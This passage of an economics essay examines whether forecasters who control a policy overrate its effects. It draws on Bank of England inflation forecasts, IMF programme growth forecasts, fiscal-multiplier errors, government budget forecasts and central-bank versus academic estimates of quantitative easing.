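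Telling people that someone will check their forecasts seems to be too weak a form of accountability to reduce their optimism. Buehler and colleagues told some students that the purpose of the study was to compare their predictions with their results. Those students were as optimistic as the rest, but they faced no penalty for being wrong. Money has more effect. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* draws on existing experiments to argue that paying for accurate predictions reduces optimistic bias, while paying for fast completion makes it worse. Agencies whose budgets depend on promised results are closer to the second arrangement.

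Paying people for accurate forecasts can fail to reveal what they believe. In a common method, a participant states a probability r of passing a test, and the experimenter draws a random probability q. If q is higher than r, the participant gets a lottery that pays with probability q. Otherwise, the participant is paid if they pass the test. Someone who cares only about money should report their true belief, p. But if they value winning by their own ability as much as an extra chance c of winning, their best report is p + c, because a higher report makes it more likely that their pay will depend on the test.

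Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2019), in *Belief elicitation when more than money matters*, estimated that a preference for control raised reported beliefs by 7%. People in control could therefore give higher forecasts than others who hold the same beliefs, even in an experiment that pays everyone for accuracy. Officials who want to keep running a programme might inflate their forecasts for the same reason.

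### From students to institutions

Professional experience does not necessarily remove the planning fallacy. Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which engineers at power stations consistently underestimated how long equipment overhauls would take. The engineers worked in teams, and group judgments are often more extreme than individual ones, so adding staff could make the underestimation worse.

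Institutions have tools that the students lacked. A central bank's statistical model, fitted to decades of data, automatically supplies an outside view. Such a model helps most with familiar measures. A developer with a new kind of safeguard has no comparable record, so its staff may have to reason from the design, much as the students reasoned from their plans. Review helps to the extent that reviewers know something the planners don't. The observers in the tutorial study had doubts and some background information, but their forecasts were still biased, in a different way.

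The null results on choice also may not generalize to officials. A participant who spends a few seconds choosing a box has little reason to become attached to it, while an official may have defended a programme for ten years. None of the experiments above randomly assigned people to run a measure or only watch it, which would be the most direct test of control.

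## Central banks' inflation forecasts against outcomes

Central banks and private economists both forecast inflation, but only central banks set interest rates. Comparing their forecasts is a rough test of whether control makes forecasters overrate their actions. The Bank of England's record is unusually well documented. After inflation passed 10% in 2022, the Bank's governing body asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), describes how the Bank makes its forecasts and compares them with those of other forecasters.

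### How the Bank of England builds a forecast

The Bank's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee sets its main interest rate, called Bank Rate, and aims for 2% inflation. Four times a year it publishes a forecast for the next three years. Staff start work five or six weeks before publication by updating the previous forecast with new data. For the current quarter and the next, they rely mostly on statistical methods that extrapolate recent figures. For later quarters they use economic models. The central model, COMPASS, is a set of equations for how households and firms spend and set prices. By the time of the review, staff used it mainly to keep the other parts of the forecast consistent, and they estimated the effects of interest rates with a separate model of households, companies and banks.

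Bank of England staff adjust the models' results by hand. Committee members see a provisional forecast three or four weeks before they set rates, and then add their own judgements. In recent rounds, for example, they decided that high inflation was feeding into wages more strongly and for longer than the models implied. Each round starts from the last one, so these judgements accumulate. The committee signs off the forecast in the week before it votes. It used to present the forecast as its "best collective judgement", but now a majority needs only to agree that it is a reasonable baseline, according to the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026).

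The Bank's staff take the government's announced tax and spending plans as given, and use market prices for future energy costs and the path of Bank Rate. These *conditioning assumptions* can lead to a forecast that the committee doesn't believe. In February 2021, staff had to assume that the government would soon stop paying the wages of workers idled by the pandemic, although most people expected an extension, so the Bank forecast high unemployment, which didn't occur. In November 2022, it forecast a long recession, largely because markets expected higher interest rates than the committee probably did.

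### Market paths and the bank's own path

The central banks of Norway, Sweden and New Zealand base their inflation forecasts on their own forecasts of interest rates instead of the market's, and they publish both.

Whether a bank assumes the interest-rate path that markets expect or chooses its own affects what an outsider can learn from its inflation forecast. Suppose inflation would be 6% without rate rises and markets expect the bank to raise rates by two points. A bank that believes each point lowers inflation by two points will forecast 2%, while one that believes each point lowers it by one will forecast 4%. If both banks instead choose their own path to reach a 2% target, the first plans two points of rises, the second plans four, and both forecast 2%. Their different beliefs appear only in the interest-rate paths. If the first bank has overrated its rate rises, it will either miss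 its inflation forecast or raise rates further than it said it would.

Actual forecasts are more complicated. A central bank may accept a slower return to target to protect employment, and traders base the market path for interest rates partly on the bank's own signals. Traders are also often wrong. Coroneo shows that in 2010 and 2011 they expected the Bank of England to raise rates when it did not, and that they later underestimated how far it would raise them to fight post-pandemic inflation.

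### Why forecasts return to 2%

The Bank's inflation forecasts for two or three years ahead stay close to 2%, while forecasts from simple statistical models vary more. This may reflect great confidence in the effect of the Bank's interest rates, but there are other possible explanations.

In its forecasts, the committee may be stating what it intends to achieve. Bernanke reports that he several times heard people ask, at the Bank and in interviews, whether the committee uses the forecast to justify its decision as much as to inform it. Aikman and Barwell's *The Bernanke Review* collects responses from economists who follow the Bank, including Sushil Wadhwani, a committee member from 1999 to 2002. Wadhwani recalls that members once made a decision that did not fit the forecast they were about to publish, so they held a last-minute meeting to change the forecast's assumptions. He thinks the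 governor of the time was right to insist on a close link between forecasts and decisions, and agrees with Bernanke that publishing forecasts the committee doesn't believe harms the Bank's public standing. But a forecast that members have altered to match their decision is weak evidence of what they expected the decision to achieve.

The model can also produce the return to 2%. In COMPASS, the central bank always adjusts rates as needed, and households and firms trust it to do so. They therefore expect 2% inflation in the long run, and inflation eventually gets there, though Bernanke notes that it tends to do so too quickly. These assumptions are compatible with any belief about how much a single rate rise achieves.

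A forecast miss is an efficacy error only if the bank was wrong about how much its rate rises would reduce inflation. As with the thermostat, a forecast that always returns to target doesn't show how strongly the forecaster thinks interest rates affect inflation.

### The misses of 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 the Bank forecast that inflation would peak at 4% at the end of that year and fall back towards 2% by the end of 2023. Inflation averaged 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 points above the forecast for that quarter.

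Bank staff later reran the forecast with actual energy prices and found that energy accounted for about 4 points of the miss. Higher export prices in other countries added almost 1 point on the Bank's usual assumptions. Staff estimate that these prices added 2 more points because companies passed on their costs faster and more fully than usual, though they made that estimate after the event. All of these are baseline errors. Bank Rate rose by 5.15 points between December 2021 and September 2023, whereas markets in August 2021 had expected a rise of 0.45 points. The extra tightening should have reduced inflation, so the other errors were, if anything, larger in total than the miss.

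The Bank of England also calculated its errors over longer periods. In the table below, a positive average error means that inflation was higher than forecast. The typical size is the square root of the average squared error, which gives extra weight to large errors. All figures are in percentage points.

| Forecast horizon | Average miss, 2015–19 | Typical size, 2015–19 | Average miss, 2022–25 | Typical size, 2022–25 |
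|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | −0.1 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Two years | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Three years | −0.1 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 4.8 |

The Bank's staff tested for bias by checking whether the average miss differed from zero by more than chance would explain. They concluded that the inflation forecasts were largely unbiased before the pandemic and too low afterwards. But a few large shocks in the same direction can make forecasts look biased even if the forecasters' method is sound. In Coroneo's figures for 2019 to 2023, the average two-year miss was 2.2 points but the median was 0.3, so a few very large misses account for most of the average.

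Shocks do not fully explain the Bank's forecast errors. Its forecasts remained too low after energy prices had peaked, and its conditioning assumptions account for little of the average error in its two-year forecasts. Bank staff think high inflation raised people's inflation expectations and wages, which pushed prices up further. In one model, this effect added nearly 1 percentage point to inflation in late 2023.

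That mistake comes closer to overrating the Bank's own influence than a wrong guess about gas prices does. Wadhwani remembers firms saying, around 2000, that they started wage negotiations from the inflation target because they expected any departure from it to be temporary. He argues that pay settlements now follow recent inflation much more closely. If the committee assumed that firms still trusted the target, it overrated its own credibility. In the formula used for policy forecasts, this counts as a baseline error because it concerns what inflation would do before any rate rise, even though the Bank's earlier actions had created that trust.

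### The opposite misses of the 2010s

In the decade before the pandemic, inflation usually stayed too low. The European Central Bank and Sweden's Riksbank repeatedly forecast that it would climb back towards 2%, and it repeatedly fell short. Coroneo found a smaller error in the same direction in Britain, where the Bank of England's two-year forecasts for 2014 to 2018 were about half a percentage point too high on average. The British result depends on the dates, because the average error is close to zero in the Bank's own evaluation, which covers forecasts made from February 2015 to November 2019.

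A central bank that overrates its power over inflation will expect to bring it back to target sooner than it does, so its forecasts should be too high when inflation is below target and too low when inflation is above it.

However, any forecaster who overestimates how quickly inflation returns to 2% will make the same mistakes, even one with no opinion about monetary policy. Suppose a forecaster expects three-quarters of any gap from 2% to close within two years, when only half of it will. If inflation starts at 6%, they forecast 3%, but it falls only to 4%. If it starts at zero, they forecast 1.5%, but it rises only to 1%.

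Coroneo's results include forecasts from an equation that predicts inflation from its own past values over the previous 15 years. The equation's average error two years ahead was −0.7 points in 2014 to 2018 and 2.1 points in 2019 to 2023, compared with −0.5 and 2.2 for the Bank. An equation can't be overconfident about a central bank, but this one was fitted to data from years when the Bank was steering inflation towards a target, so its forecasts may reflect some of the effects of past policy.

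### Whether the Bank overrated its rate rises

The slope test that Blanchard and Leigh used for budget cuts can also be applied to interest rates. If the Bank of England overestimates the effect of its rate rises, inflation should exceed its forecasts by more when those forecasts include larger rises. A 2024 study by Kanngiesser and Willems, as summarised by the Bank, applied this test to forecasts from 2011 to 2024. The results suggest that the Bank may instead have underestimated how strongly and how quickly higher rates reduce inflation.

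The Bank's staff also concluded that the recent rate rises affected economic output sooner than they had assumed, but by less. If both findings are right, the Bank underestimated the benefit of its rate rises and overestimated the harm, which is the opposite of what a forecaster would do to make the policy look good.

The evidence on inflation is tentative. The Bank warns that the results can change with the period chosen and the treatment of extreme observations. The test also uses only two variables at a time. If markets expected high interest rates when energy was expensive, for instance, and energy prices then fell unexpectedly, inflation would come in below forecast and the shortfall would look like an effect of the rate rises.

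Some critics also think the Bank underrated its own influence in 2021, when its very low interest rates and large bond purchases, known as quantitative easing, were still stimulating the economy. Jagjit Chadha, then director of the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, argues in Aikman and Barwell's collection that the Bank failed to understand how much monetary and fiscal policy was adding to demand. On this account, the Bank let inflation rise because it underestimated its stimulus.

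### The comparison with private forecasters

Bernanke compared the Bank's one-year inflation forecasts with those of other central banks and with the average of a large panel of private forecasters. The table gives the typical size of their errors in percentage points. The private panel forecast British inflation, while each central bank forecast its own country's or region's.

| Forecaster | 2015–19 | Start of 2020 to early 2021 | Spring 2021 to autumn 2023 |
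|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 1.02 | 4.60 |
| Private forecasters | 0.62 | 1.25 | 4.67 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 0.96 | 4.99 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 1.12 | 5.01 |
| Canada | 0.41 | 1.30 | 3.07 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 0.71 | 3.63 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 0.46 | 4.22 |

The other central banks also set their own interest rates, so their similar errors can't show whether control matters. The similarity suggests that global shocks mattered more than anything specific to the Bank of England. Publishing its own rate path did not obviously reduce a bank's errors either. Sweden and Norway both do this, and in the last period Sweden had the largest errors and Norway some of the smallest, though the shocks differed between countries.

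The private forecasters' errors were almost the same size as the Bank's, and the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.97. If controlling monetary policy had led the Bank to forecast inflation two percentage points lower than everyone else, the difference would be obvious.

A smaller difference could go undetected, because the correlation would still be perfect if the Bank always forecast half a point less inflation than the private panel. A year is also a short time for interest rates to take full effect, so an error about their power might appear only later. The Bank of England's survey of outside forecasters provides some evidence over longer periods. Their typical errors two and three years ahead were about the same as the Bank of England's.

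Coroneo formally tested the Bank's forecasts against those of about 30 outside forecasters, using a Treasury survey from 2004 to 2023. The Bank and the outsiders were about equally accurate at almost every horizon and by almost every measure. The only significant difference was that outsiders were more prone to forecast too much inflation a year ahead. But the survey supplied only one usable forecast a year for each horizon, and a test with 20 observations could easily miss a modest bias.

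The larger problem is that private forecasters may not be independent of the Bank. They can read its forecasts, and many may assume that inflation will return to 2% because the Bank has promised it. If the Bank overrated its power and outsiders believed it, both would make the same errors and the comparison would show no effect of control. Coroneo adds that both groups may rely on the market path for interest rates, and would then also share any error in it.

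Some outsiders did disagree. Wadhwani writes that several economists, including former committee members, warned of higher inflation as early as November 2020. Some of them had noticed that the money supply was growing very fast. This shows that outsiders were free to reach a different view, but not that they forecast better in general. A fair comparison would also have to count economists who wrongly warned of inflation in other years.

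It would be better to compare how much insiders and outsiders expect a given rate rise to reduce inflation. The Bank already publishes some of the necessary information in a second forecast that assumes a constant interest rate. If it forecasts 3% inflation with constant rates and 2.5% with rates one point higher, it believes that one point of tightening lowers inflation by half a point. But Peter Westaway, who once oversaw a review of the Bank's models, points out that if people expected a different interest-rate path, the exchange rate and share prices would change at once. The half-point estimate therefore depends on how staff treat those changes.

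### Critics who wanted more

Bernanke recommended that the Bank replace or overhaul COMPASS, study its errors systematically and publish more scenarios, including some with different interest-rate paths. He left open whether the committee should publish its own preferred path.

Chris Giles of the *Financial Times* thought Bernanke had avoided the main issue, since the Bank would keep publishing forecasts based on assumptions its committee might not believe. Michael Grady, who used to produce the Bank's forecast, also wanted the committee to publish a path for interest rates, so that people could see how it planned to return inflation to target. Charles Goodhart, a former committee member, defended Bernanke's caution because he thought the public would pay too much attention to the official path. Adrian Pagan, an Australian economist, warned that people in Australia had treated such a path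 as a commitment and based decisions on it.

Other critics in Aikman and Barwell's collection objected to the committee's role in making the forecast. Chadha argued that members become defensive when they both produce and use the forecast, and proposed that staff produce it instead. Helen Thomas, who runs a financial research firm, thought the Bank had to choose between a forecast that informs the decision and one that justifies it. Under Chadha's proposal, the forecasters would not vote on interest rates, but they would still work for the institution that sets them.

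Giles also wanted the Bank to examine its errors in public. The Bank has since begun to do so with its 2026 evaluation, and it released the data and computer code. Grady asked for the main model's code and its estimated responses to policy changes, which would let outsiders compare the Bank's view of its power with their own.

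## IMF and government forecasts that build in planned policy

The slope test gave only a tentative result for the Bank of England, and one bank provides few independent cases. Growth and budget forecasts provide many more, because dozens of governments plan to reduce their deficits each year, by amounts that vary widely. The IMF forecasts growth for all its member countries but helps design the policies of only some of them. Its record can therefore show whether forecast errors are larger when the planned action is larger, and whether the forecaster's influence over the action affects those errors.

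### How an IMF loan programme works

A country usually asks for an IMF programme when it is struggling to pay for imports and foreign debts. IMF staff negotiate policies with its government, typically a smaller budget deficit, tighter credit and some reforms. They agree on numerical targets and forecast growth assuming the government will meet them. If the Executive Board approves the programme, the IMF pays out the loan in instalments, and staff check the government's progress before each payment.

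The IMF helps to design the policy and can withhold money, but the government has to pass the budget and collect the taxes. The two sides also agree on the growth forecast. *Macrofinancial Causes of Optimism in Growth Forecasts* (Carrière-Swallow and Marzluf, 2021) explains that the IMF is not allowed to lend to a country whose public debt looks unsustainable, and that this judgement depends heavily on expected growth. Both sides may therefore want a high forecast.

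The IMF also monitors every member's economy, a task it calls *surveillance*. Twice a year, staff publish growth forecasts that take account of each government's plans, but the IMF has no loan to withhold if the government changes course. If control makes forecasters overrate a policy, then as plans get larger, forecast errors should rise more steeply in loan programmes than under surveillance.

### Larger plans and higher growth forecasts

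Ismail, Perrelli and Yang (2020) made this comparison in *Optimism Bias in Growth Forecasts*, using IMF forecasts for 170 economies from 2003 to 2017, including those for 55 loan programmes. They excluded loans on easier terms for poor countries from the programme group. They subtracted actual growth from predicted growth, so a positive error means optimism. They then tested whether the error rose with planned improvements in the primary budget balance (revenue minus spending other than interest) and in the current account (roughly what a country earns from abroad minus what it spends there).

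They counted a plan as large if it exceeded the country's usual change by at least half a standard deviation. They also allowed for errors in forecasting commodity prices and trading partners' growth. Adding up their coefficients gives the slopes below. Each slope shows how many percentage points too high the growth forecast was for every 1% of GDP in planned improvement.

| Planned improvement in | Surveillance, ordinary plan | Surveillance, large plan | Programme, ordinary plan | Programme, large plan |
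|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget balance | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Current account | 0.02 | 0.43 | −0.15 | 0.27 |

When a government planned to improve its budget by 3% of GDP in one year, the growth forecast was about 0.3 points too high under IMF surveillance and 0.8 points too high in an IMF programme. A control bias would produce that difference. But when governments planned large current account changes, forecasts were more optimistic under surveillance, where the IMF had less control.

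Neither difference between programme and surveillance forecasts is stable. The extra slope for programme budgets is significant only at the 10% level and disappears in forecasts made from 2009 to 2016. The programme difference for the current account changes sign between the earlier and later years. But forecasts for large plans are more optimistic in both periods, for both the budget balance and the current account.

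Programme forecasts were also slightly less optimistic on average than surveillance forecasts. Ismail and colleagues cite a 2014 evaluation which found that countries that had ever had a programme received less optimistic forecasts while one was running. Beaudry and Willems (2018), in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, found that IMF forecasts of the next year's growth were 0.58 points too high on average from 1990 to 2016. Comparing each country with itself at other times, they estimated that being in a programme added 0.15 or 0.36 points to this error, depending on the method. Chance could explain either figure, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

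IMF mission chiefs lead the teams that forecast each country's growth, and the IMF regularly moves them between countries. Beaudry and Willems also found that a chief whose forecasts for other countries had been too high tended to raise the forecast for the next country too. Some of the IMF's optimism therefore depends on who makes the forecast, regardless of the IMF's power over policy.

The surveillance results show that the IMF can make this mistake without controlling the policy. But they don't fully separate the effect of control from that of belief, because the IMF also advises countries it doesn't lend to, and its staff may have faith in a plan they recommended but can't enforce.

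From 2008 to 2010, IMF forecasts tended to be too optimistic when countries requested a programme, and staff corrected them at the first review a few months later. Ismail and colleagues suggest that high growth forecasts may have made ambitious programmes easier to approve. The timing fits that explanation, because by the first review the pressure to win approval had passed, while the IMF's control over the programme was much the same. But staff also had several more months of data by then, so incentives may not be the whole reason for the correction.

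### Which error the slopes reveal

Ismail and colleagues think forecasters underestimated how much large budget cuts reduce growth. A government may start by cutting waste, which does little harm to the economy, and then have to cut more valuable spending. A forecaster who assumes that every cut does the same damage will be most wrong about the largest plans.

They also estimated the slope using actual budget improvements, counting only the part that the plans had predicted. For each 1% of GDP of improvement, growth forecasts were too high by 0.25 points under surveillance and by 0.56 points in programmes. We would expect these steeper slopes if governments did less than they planned. Doing less should have reduced the harm to growth, so departures from the plans probably don't explain why growth fell short of the forecasts.

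Baseline errors are harder to exclude because, as Gros and colleagues pointed out, staff who expect too much growth also expect the budget to improve. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, found that each percentage point of unexpected growth goes with a budget improvement of about half a percent of GDP. Overestimating growth by two points would therefore add about 1% of GDP to the budget improvement that appears to be planned.

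The current account is less exposed to this problem. Faster growth usually draws in imports, so staff who expect too much growth should predict a smaller improvement in the current account. Unless staff were too hopeful about exports, the slope for the current account is therefore better evidence of an efficacy error. The programmes aim to close a gap in foreign payments, and lost growth is a side effect.

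### The dispute over austerity in 2010

Blanchard and Leigh tried to avoid the problem with budget figures by using the structural balance, which economists adjust to remove the effects of booms and slumps, but the problem remains if that adjustment is imperfect. Their slope for growth over 2010 and 2011 together was −1.1, with a standard error of 0.26, and planned cutbacks accounted for half the variation in the forecast errors.

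The slope measures the error in the *fiscal multiplier*, which is the percentage of output lost for each 1% of GDP in cutbacks. Forecasters rarely state the multiplier they use, but Blanchard and Leigh argue from earlier research that they assumed about 0.5. Adding the slope gives a true multiplier of about 1.6. With these multipliers, a country planning cutbacks of 3% of GDP would have expected to lose 1.5% of its output but would actually have lost 4.8%.

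The old multiplier came mostly from years when central banks could cut interest rates to soften the effect of cutbacks. By 2010 many rates were already near zero. Many households and firms also couldn't borrow, so they spent less as soon as their incomes fell. For each 1% of GDP in planned cutbacks, investment was 2.7% below forecast and unemployment was 0.6 percentage points above it.

Underestimating this side effect could also have led governments to overrate the main effect, the reduction in the deficit. Suppose a government cuts spending by 1% of GDP and loses revenue worth 0.5% of GDP for every 1% fall in output, in line with Frankel's estimate. With a multiplier of 0.5, the deficit falls by 0.75% of GDP. With a multiplier of 1.6, it falls by only 0.2%. This calculation is rough, but a 2003 IMF evaluation cited by Ismail and colleagues is consistent with it. In programmes that planned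 large budget improvements, the evaluation attributed missed targets mainly to weak revenue, not overspending.

Critics questioned how far the result depended on a few countries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) suggested that it depended on including Greece, according to *Update Blanchard and Leigh estimates*, a reply from CPB, the Dutch government's economic forecasting bureau. When Blanchard and Leigh dropped Greece and Germany, which had the largest policy changes, the slope shrank to −0.78. It was −0.81 without the five countries that had IMF loan programmes, including Greece. Greece therefore made the slope steeper, but the error remained in countries without an IMF loan.

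The result is weaker outside Europe. Across 36 advanced economies the slope was −0.54, which could be due to chance. Blanchard and Leigh attribute the weaker result to outliers such as New Zealand, where an earthquake struck after the forecast. A method that gives outliers less weight produced a slope of −0.96. In 14 emerging economies the slope was zero.

The economists Alesina, Favero and Giavazzi proposed that interest rates might explain the pattern. An article in the Italian online journal Economia e Politica tested this by adding interest rates to the regression. The slope fell to about −0.8 and remained statistically significant.

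The slope also changed over time. It was −0.70 for forecasts made in 2009, −1.10 in 2010, −0.47 in 2011 and −0.36 in 2012, although the last two figures are based partly on revised forecasts because final data did not yet exist. Blanchard and Leigh (2014), in *Learning about Fiscal Multipliers from Growth Forecast Errors*, suggest that forecasters learned from their mistakes, that the multiplier shrank, or both.

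Forecasters' control over policy does not explain this timing well. If they had a lasting tendency to play down the harm of policies they favoured, it should also have appeared between 1997 and 2008, but the slope was near zero in those years. The timing better fits an efficacy error, in which forecasters applied a multiplier from normal times to an abnormal period.

The differences between forecasters support that reading. For the 17 economies that all four covered, the slope was −1.13 for the IMF, −0.90 for the European Commission, −0.77 for the Economist Intelligence Unit and −0.53 for the OECD. The Economist Intelligence Unit, the only private forecaster, was in the middle, and the gaps are small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate. Blanchard and Leigh note that the OECD had published multipliers closer to 1, which may explain its smaller error.

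### Credit booms that forecasters missed

Growth can also disappoint for reasons unrelated to the programme. Carrière-Swallow and Marzluf examined 306 IMF programmes approved from 2000 to 2019, this time including loans to poor countries. Over the first two years, growth averaged 0.76 points a year less than forecast. Much of this shortfall was bad luck. Programmes approved in 2008 and 2019, just before the financial crisis and the pandemic, had a median shortfall of nearly 3.1 points a year. For loans on ordinary terms approved in other years, the median was 0.07, so about half of those forecasts were too low.

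Forecasters could have foreseen some of the remaining errors. Carrière-Swallow and Marzluf measured how far lending to households and firms, relative to GDP, had risen above its recent trend, using only data available when the IMF approved each programme. In the 218 programmes with enough data, a typical credit boom of about 8 points before the programme went with a growth forecast that was 0.6 points a year too high.

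The IMF might have prescribed harsher policies after credit booms and underestimated how much they would reduce output. To test this, Carrière-Swallow and Marzluf added the planned changes in monetary, financial and budget policy to the regression, and credit still predicted the forecast errors. The coefficient on planned budget improvements was 0.17, with a standard error of 0.14, which is consistent with either no error in the assumed multiplier or a substantial one. The coefficient was close to zero in a larger set of programme forecasts that included those made at reviews.

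Carrière-Swallow and Marzluf also found that governments were no more likely to miss their planned monetary and financial changes after a credit boom than at other times. The best remaining explanation is a baseline error. Forecasters seem to have mistaken temporary booms for lasting financial development, so they didn't expect lending to fall back and reduce growth.

Private forecasters made the same mistake. Each point of excess credit growth raised the error by 0.06 points a year in IMF programme forecasts, 0.02 in surveillance forecasts and 0.03 in private ones. The IMF did not create the credit booms, so the larger increase in programme forecasts does not show that control over policy raised the error. Countries whose booms end badly are probably also more likely to ask for a loan.

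### Governments' forecasts of their own budgets

A finance ministry has more control than the IMF, since it often writes both the budget and the forecast. Frankel collected official forecasts from 33 countries, 26 of them European. The table shows how far the forecasts exceeded the outcomes on average.

| Years ahead | Budget balance, % of GDP | Growth, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2 | 0.4 |
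| Two | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Three | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Growth errors account for much of the budget optimism. If each percentage point of missing growth worsens the budget balance by about half a percent of GDP, the growth error three years ahead explains about 0.9 points of the 1.5-point budget error. Frankel also found that governments were more optimistic when output was far above or below its trend. They expected booms to last and slumps to pass quickly. These are mainly baseline errors, although a ministry that overrated its own growth policies would also forecast too much growth.

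The remaining 0.6 points could come from governments failing to deliver their planned budgets. Frankel notes that a budget may state what ministers want to achieve, and that political pressure then raises spending. Officials may expect this and still set an ambitious target, to get as close to it as they can. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* (Frankel and Schreger, 2016) cites research on European budgets that fits this account. That research found that gaps between the budget and the first results came mostly from spending forecasts that were too low.

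Frankel describes one clear case of a government overrating its own policy. In 2001 the White House predicted budget surpluses totalling nearly $5 trillion over ten years, but the outlook soon changed to a deficit of about the same size. Frankel attributes part of the error to a belief that tax cuts would stimulate growth enough to raise revenue, but does not estimate how much of the $10 trillion change came from that belief.

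Euro countries' forecasts help separate the effect of incentives from the effect of control. Under the Stability and Growth Pact, these countries must keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. Frankel found that their budget forecasts were especially optimistic during booms. In the five years before joining the euro, successful candidates overestimated growth but showed no clear optimism about their budgets. Governments controlled their budgets in both periods. Frankel suggests the forecasts differed because admission depended on actual deficits, so an optimistic forecast would not have helped a country join.

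Frankel and Schreger compared official forecasts with the average private forecast made at about the same time. Positive figures again mean optimism.

| Forecast | Average government error | Average private error |
|---|---|---|
| Budget balance, one year ahead | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Budget balance, two years ahead | 1.06 | 0.58 |
| Growth, one year ahead | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Growth, two years ahead | 1.24 | 1.11 |

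Governments were more optimistic than private forecasters in every row, by more than chance would explain. In forecasts two years ahead, private forecasters' error was nearly nine-tenths as large as governments' for growth, but only about half as large for the budget. The gap is therefore widest for the budget, which governments control most directly, as we would expect if control makes forecasters more optimistic.

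Euro governments' deficit forecasts look more like attempts to comply on paper with the legal limit of 3% than sincere overestimates of what their policies would achieve. From 1999 to 2007, these governments almost never predicted a deficit above the limit, while private forecasters did so freely. A ministry that overrated its policies in good faith would have had no reason to stop at the limit. In Greece, the extreme case, the government forecast in 2000 that the deficit would fall below 2% of GDP within a year and below 1% the year after, and then turn into a surplus. The deficit was actually 4% to 5%, and the government published similar forecasts every year for the next decade.

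*How Accurate Are Private Sector Fiscal Forecasts?* examined nine advanced economies from 1993 to 2013 and found that private budget forecasts were also typically too optimistic, by amounts that varied between countries. Comparing official forecasts with private ones therefore misses any optimism they share, as in the Bank of England comparison.

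## Insiders' and outsiders' estimates of the same kind of intervention

A forecast of growth or inflation combines the forecaster's view of a policy with their view of everything else in the economy. Studies of what a policy achieved are easier to compare, because each one gives an estimate of the effect itself, β̂. If researchers who work for the body responsible for a policy regularly report larger effects than researchers elsewhere, their stake in the policy may be affecting their judgement. Most of these estimates are made after the event, but they matter for forecasting because an agency can use its evaluation of one programme to predict the results of the next.

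### Quantitative easing

In quantitative easing (QE), a central bank creates money and uses it to buy large amounts of government bonds and other securities, which pushes down long-term interest rates. Many central banks used it after the 2008 financial crisis, when their short-term rates were already close to zero.

In *Fifty shades of QE* (2021), Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues collected 54 studies that estimated the effect of QE and similar programmes on output or prices in the United States, Britain or the euro area. They classed each of the 116 authors by their main employer when the study first appeared. Authors at central banks counted as central bankers, and those at the Bank for International Settlements, which works closely with central banks, counted as half a central banker. Everyone else counted as an academic.

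The table gives the average of each study's largest estimated effect. Because some programmes were much bigger than others, Fabo and colleagues also scaled the estimates to purchases worth 1% of a country's annual GDP.

| Peak effect on | At least one central bank author | No central bank author |
|---|---|---|
| Output, whole programme | 1.75% | 1.00% |
| Output, per 1% of GDP purchased | 0.28% | 0.11% |
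| Price level, whole programme | 1.79% | 0.54% |
| Price level, per 1% of GDP purchased | 0.24% | 0.05% |

Among studies that reported whether the effect on output was statistically significant, all the central bank studies found a significant effect, compared with half of the academic ones. Central bankers also described their results in more favourable language than academics did.

Central bankers were about 32 percentage points more likely than outside researchers to use an economic model like the Bank of England's COMPASS rather than one that relies mainly on statistical relationships in past data. They were also about 20 points less likely to judge significance by the strict 95% standard, although chance could explain either difference. The gap in estimated effects remained when Fabo and colleagues compared studies that used the same type of model. But researchers using either type still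 make many smaller choices, and those who hope for a large effect could choose in ways that increase their estimates.

### The dispute over outliers

Weale and Wieladek (2022), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, objected that a few extreme estimates produced much of the gap. They disclosed that they had a stake in the question, since both had worked at the Bank of England and the 54 studies include their own.

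Fabo and colleagues had used ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared errors, so one very large estimate can move the fitted line a long way. Weale and Wieladek tried median regression, which minimises the absolute errors and so compares typical studies. They also tried MS regression, which goes further by giving extreme estimates little or no weight.

The next table shows how much larger the estimated peak effect is, in percentage points per 1% of GDP purchased, when all of a study's authors are central bankers than when none are. The p-value is the probability of finding a gap at least that large if affiliation made no difference. All figures control for the country studied, the number of authors and their experience.

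| Method | Output gap | p-value | Price gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.152 | 0.06 | 0.200 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary least squares without the most extreme estimates | 0.097 | 0.08 | 0.146 | 0.004 |
| Median regression | 0.041 | 0.59 | 0.069 | 0.38 |
| MS regression | 0.000 | 1.00 | 0.044 | 0.72 |

Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2023) replied, in a second paper also titled *Fifty Shades of QE*, that there was no reason to give the outliers less weight. The ten studies with the largest peak effects on output all had at least one central bank author, as did the 17 with the largest peak effects on prices. Peer-reviewed journals had published the five studies with the largest output effects, including one by Weale and Wieladek. Senior officials at the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the Bank of England had cited several of the outliers in speeches.

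Central bankers' estimates were higher than outsiders' in 151 of 152 comparisons, though most of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparisons covered eight measures of the effect, each at 19 points in the distribution of results, from the lowest estimates to the highest.

That count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all 152 comparisons draw on the same 54 studies. A large estimate isn't correct just because it is cited, especially by someone who runs the policy. But there is a good reason to keep the outliers when asking whether insiders overrate their actions. If nine insiders estimate an effect of 0.1 and a tenth estimates 1.1, their median is 0.1 and their mean is 0.2. The median describes the typical insider but misses the tenth's effect on the group, which the mean includes. In the QE studies, the very high estimates came almost entirely from teams that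 included central bankers. The typical central bank study may be little or no more favourable than an academic one.

In a shorter version of their paper that appeared after the reply, Weale and Wieladek (2023) accepted that the outliers were relevant to the size of the gap, but maintained that they distort conclusions about its statistical significance.

### Careers, managers and control

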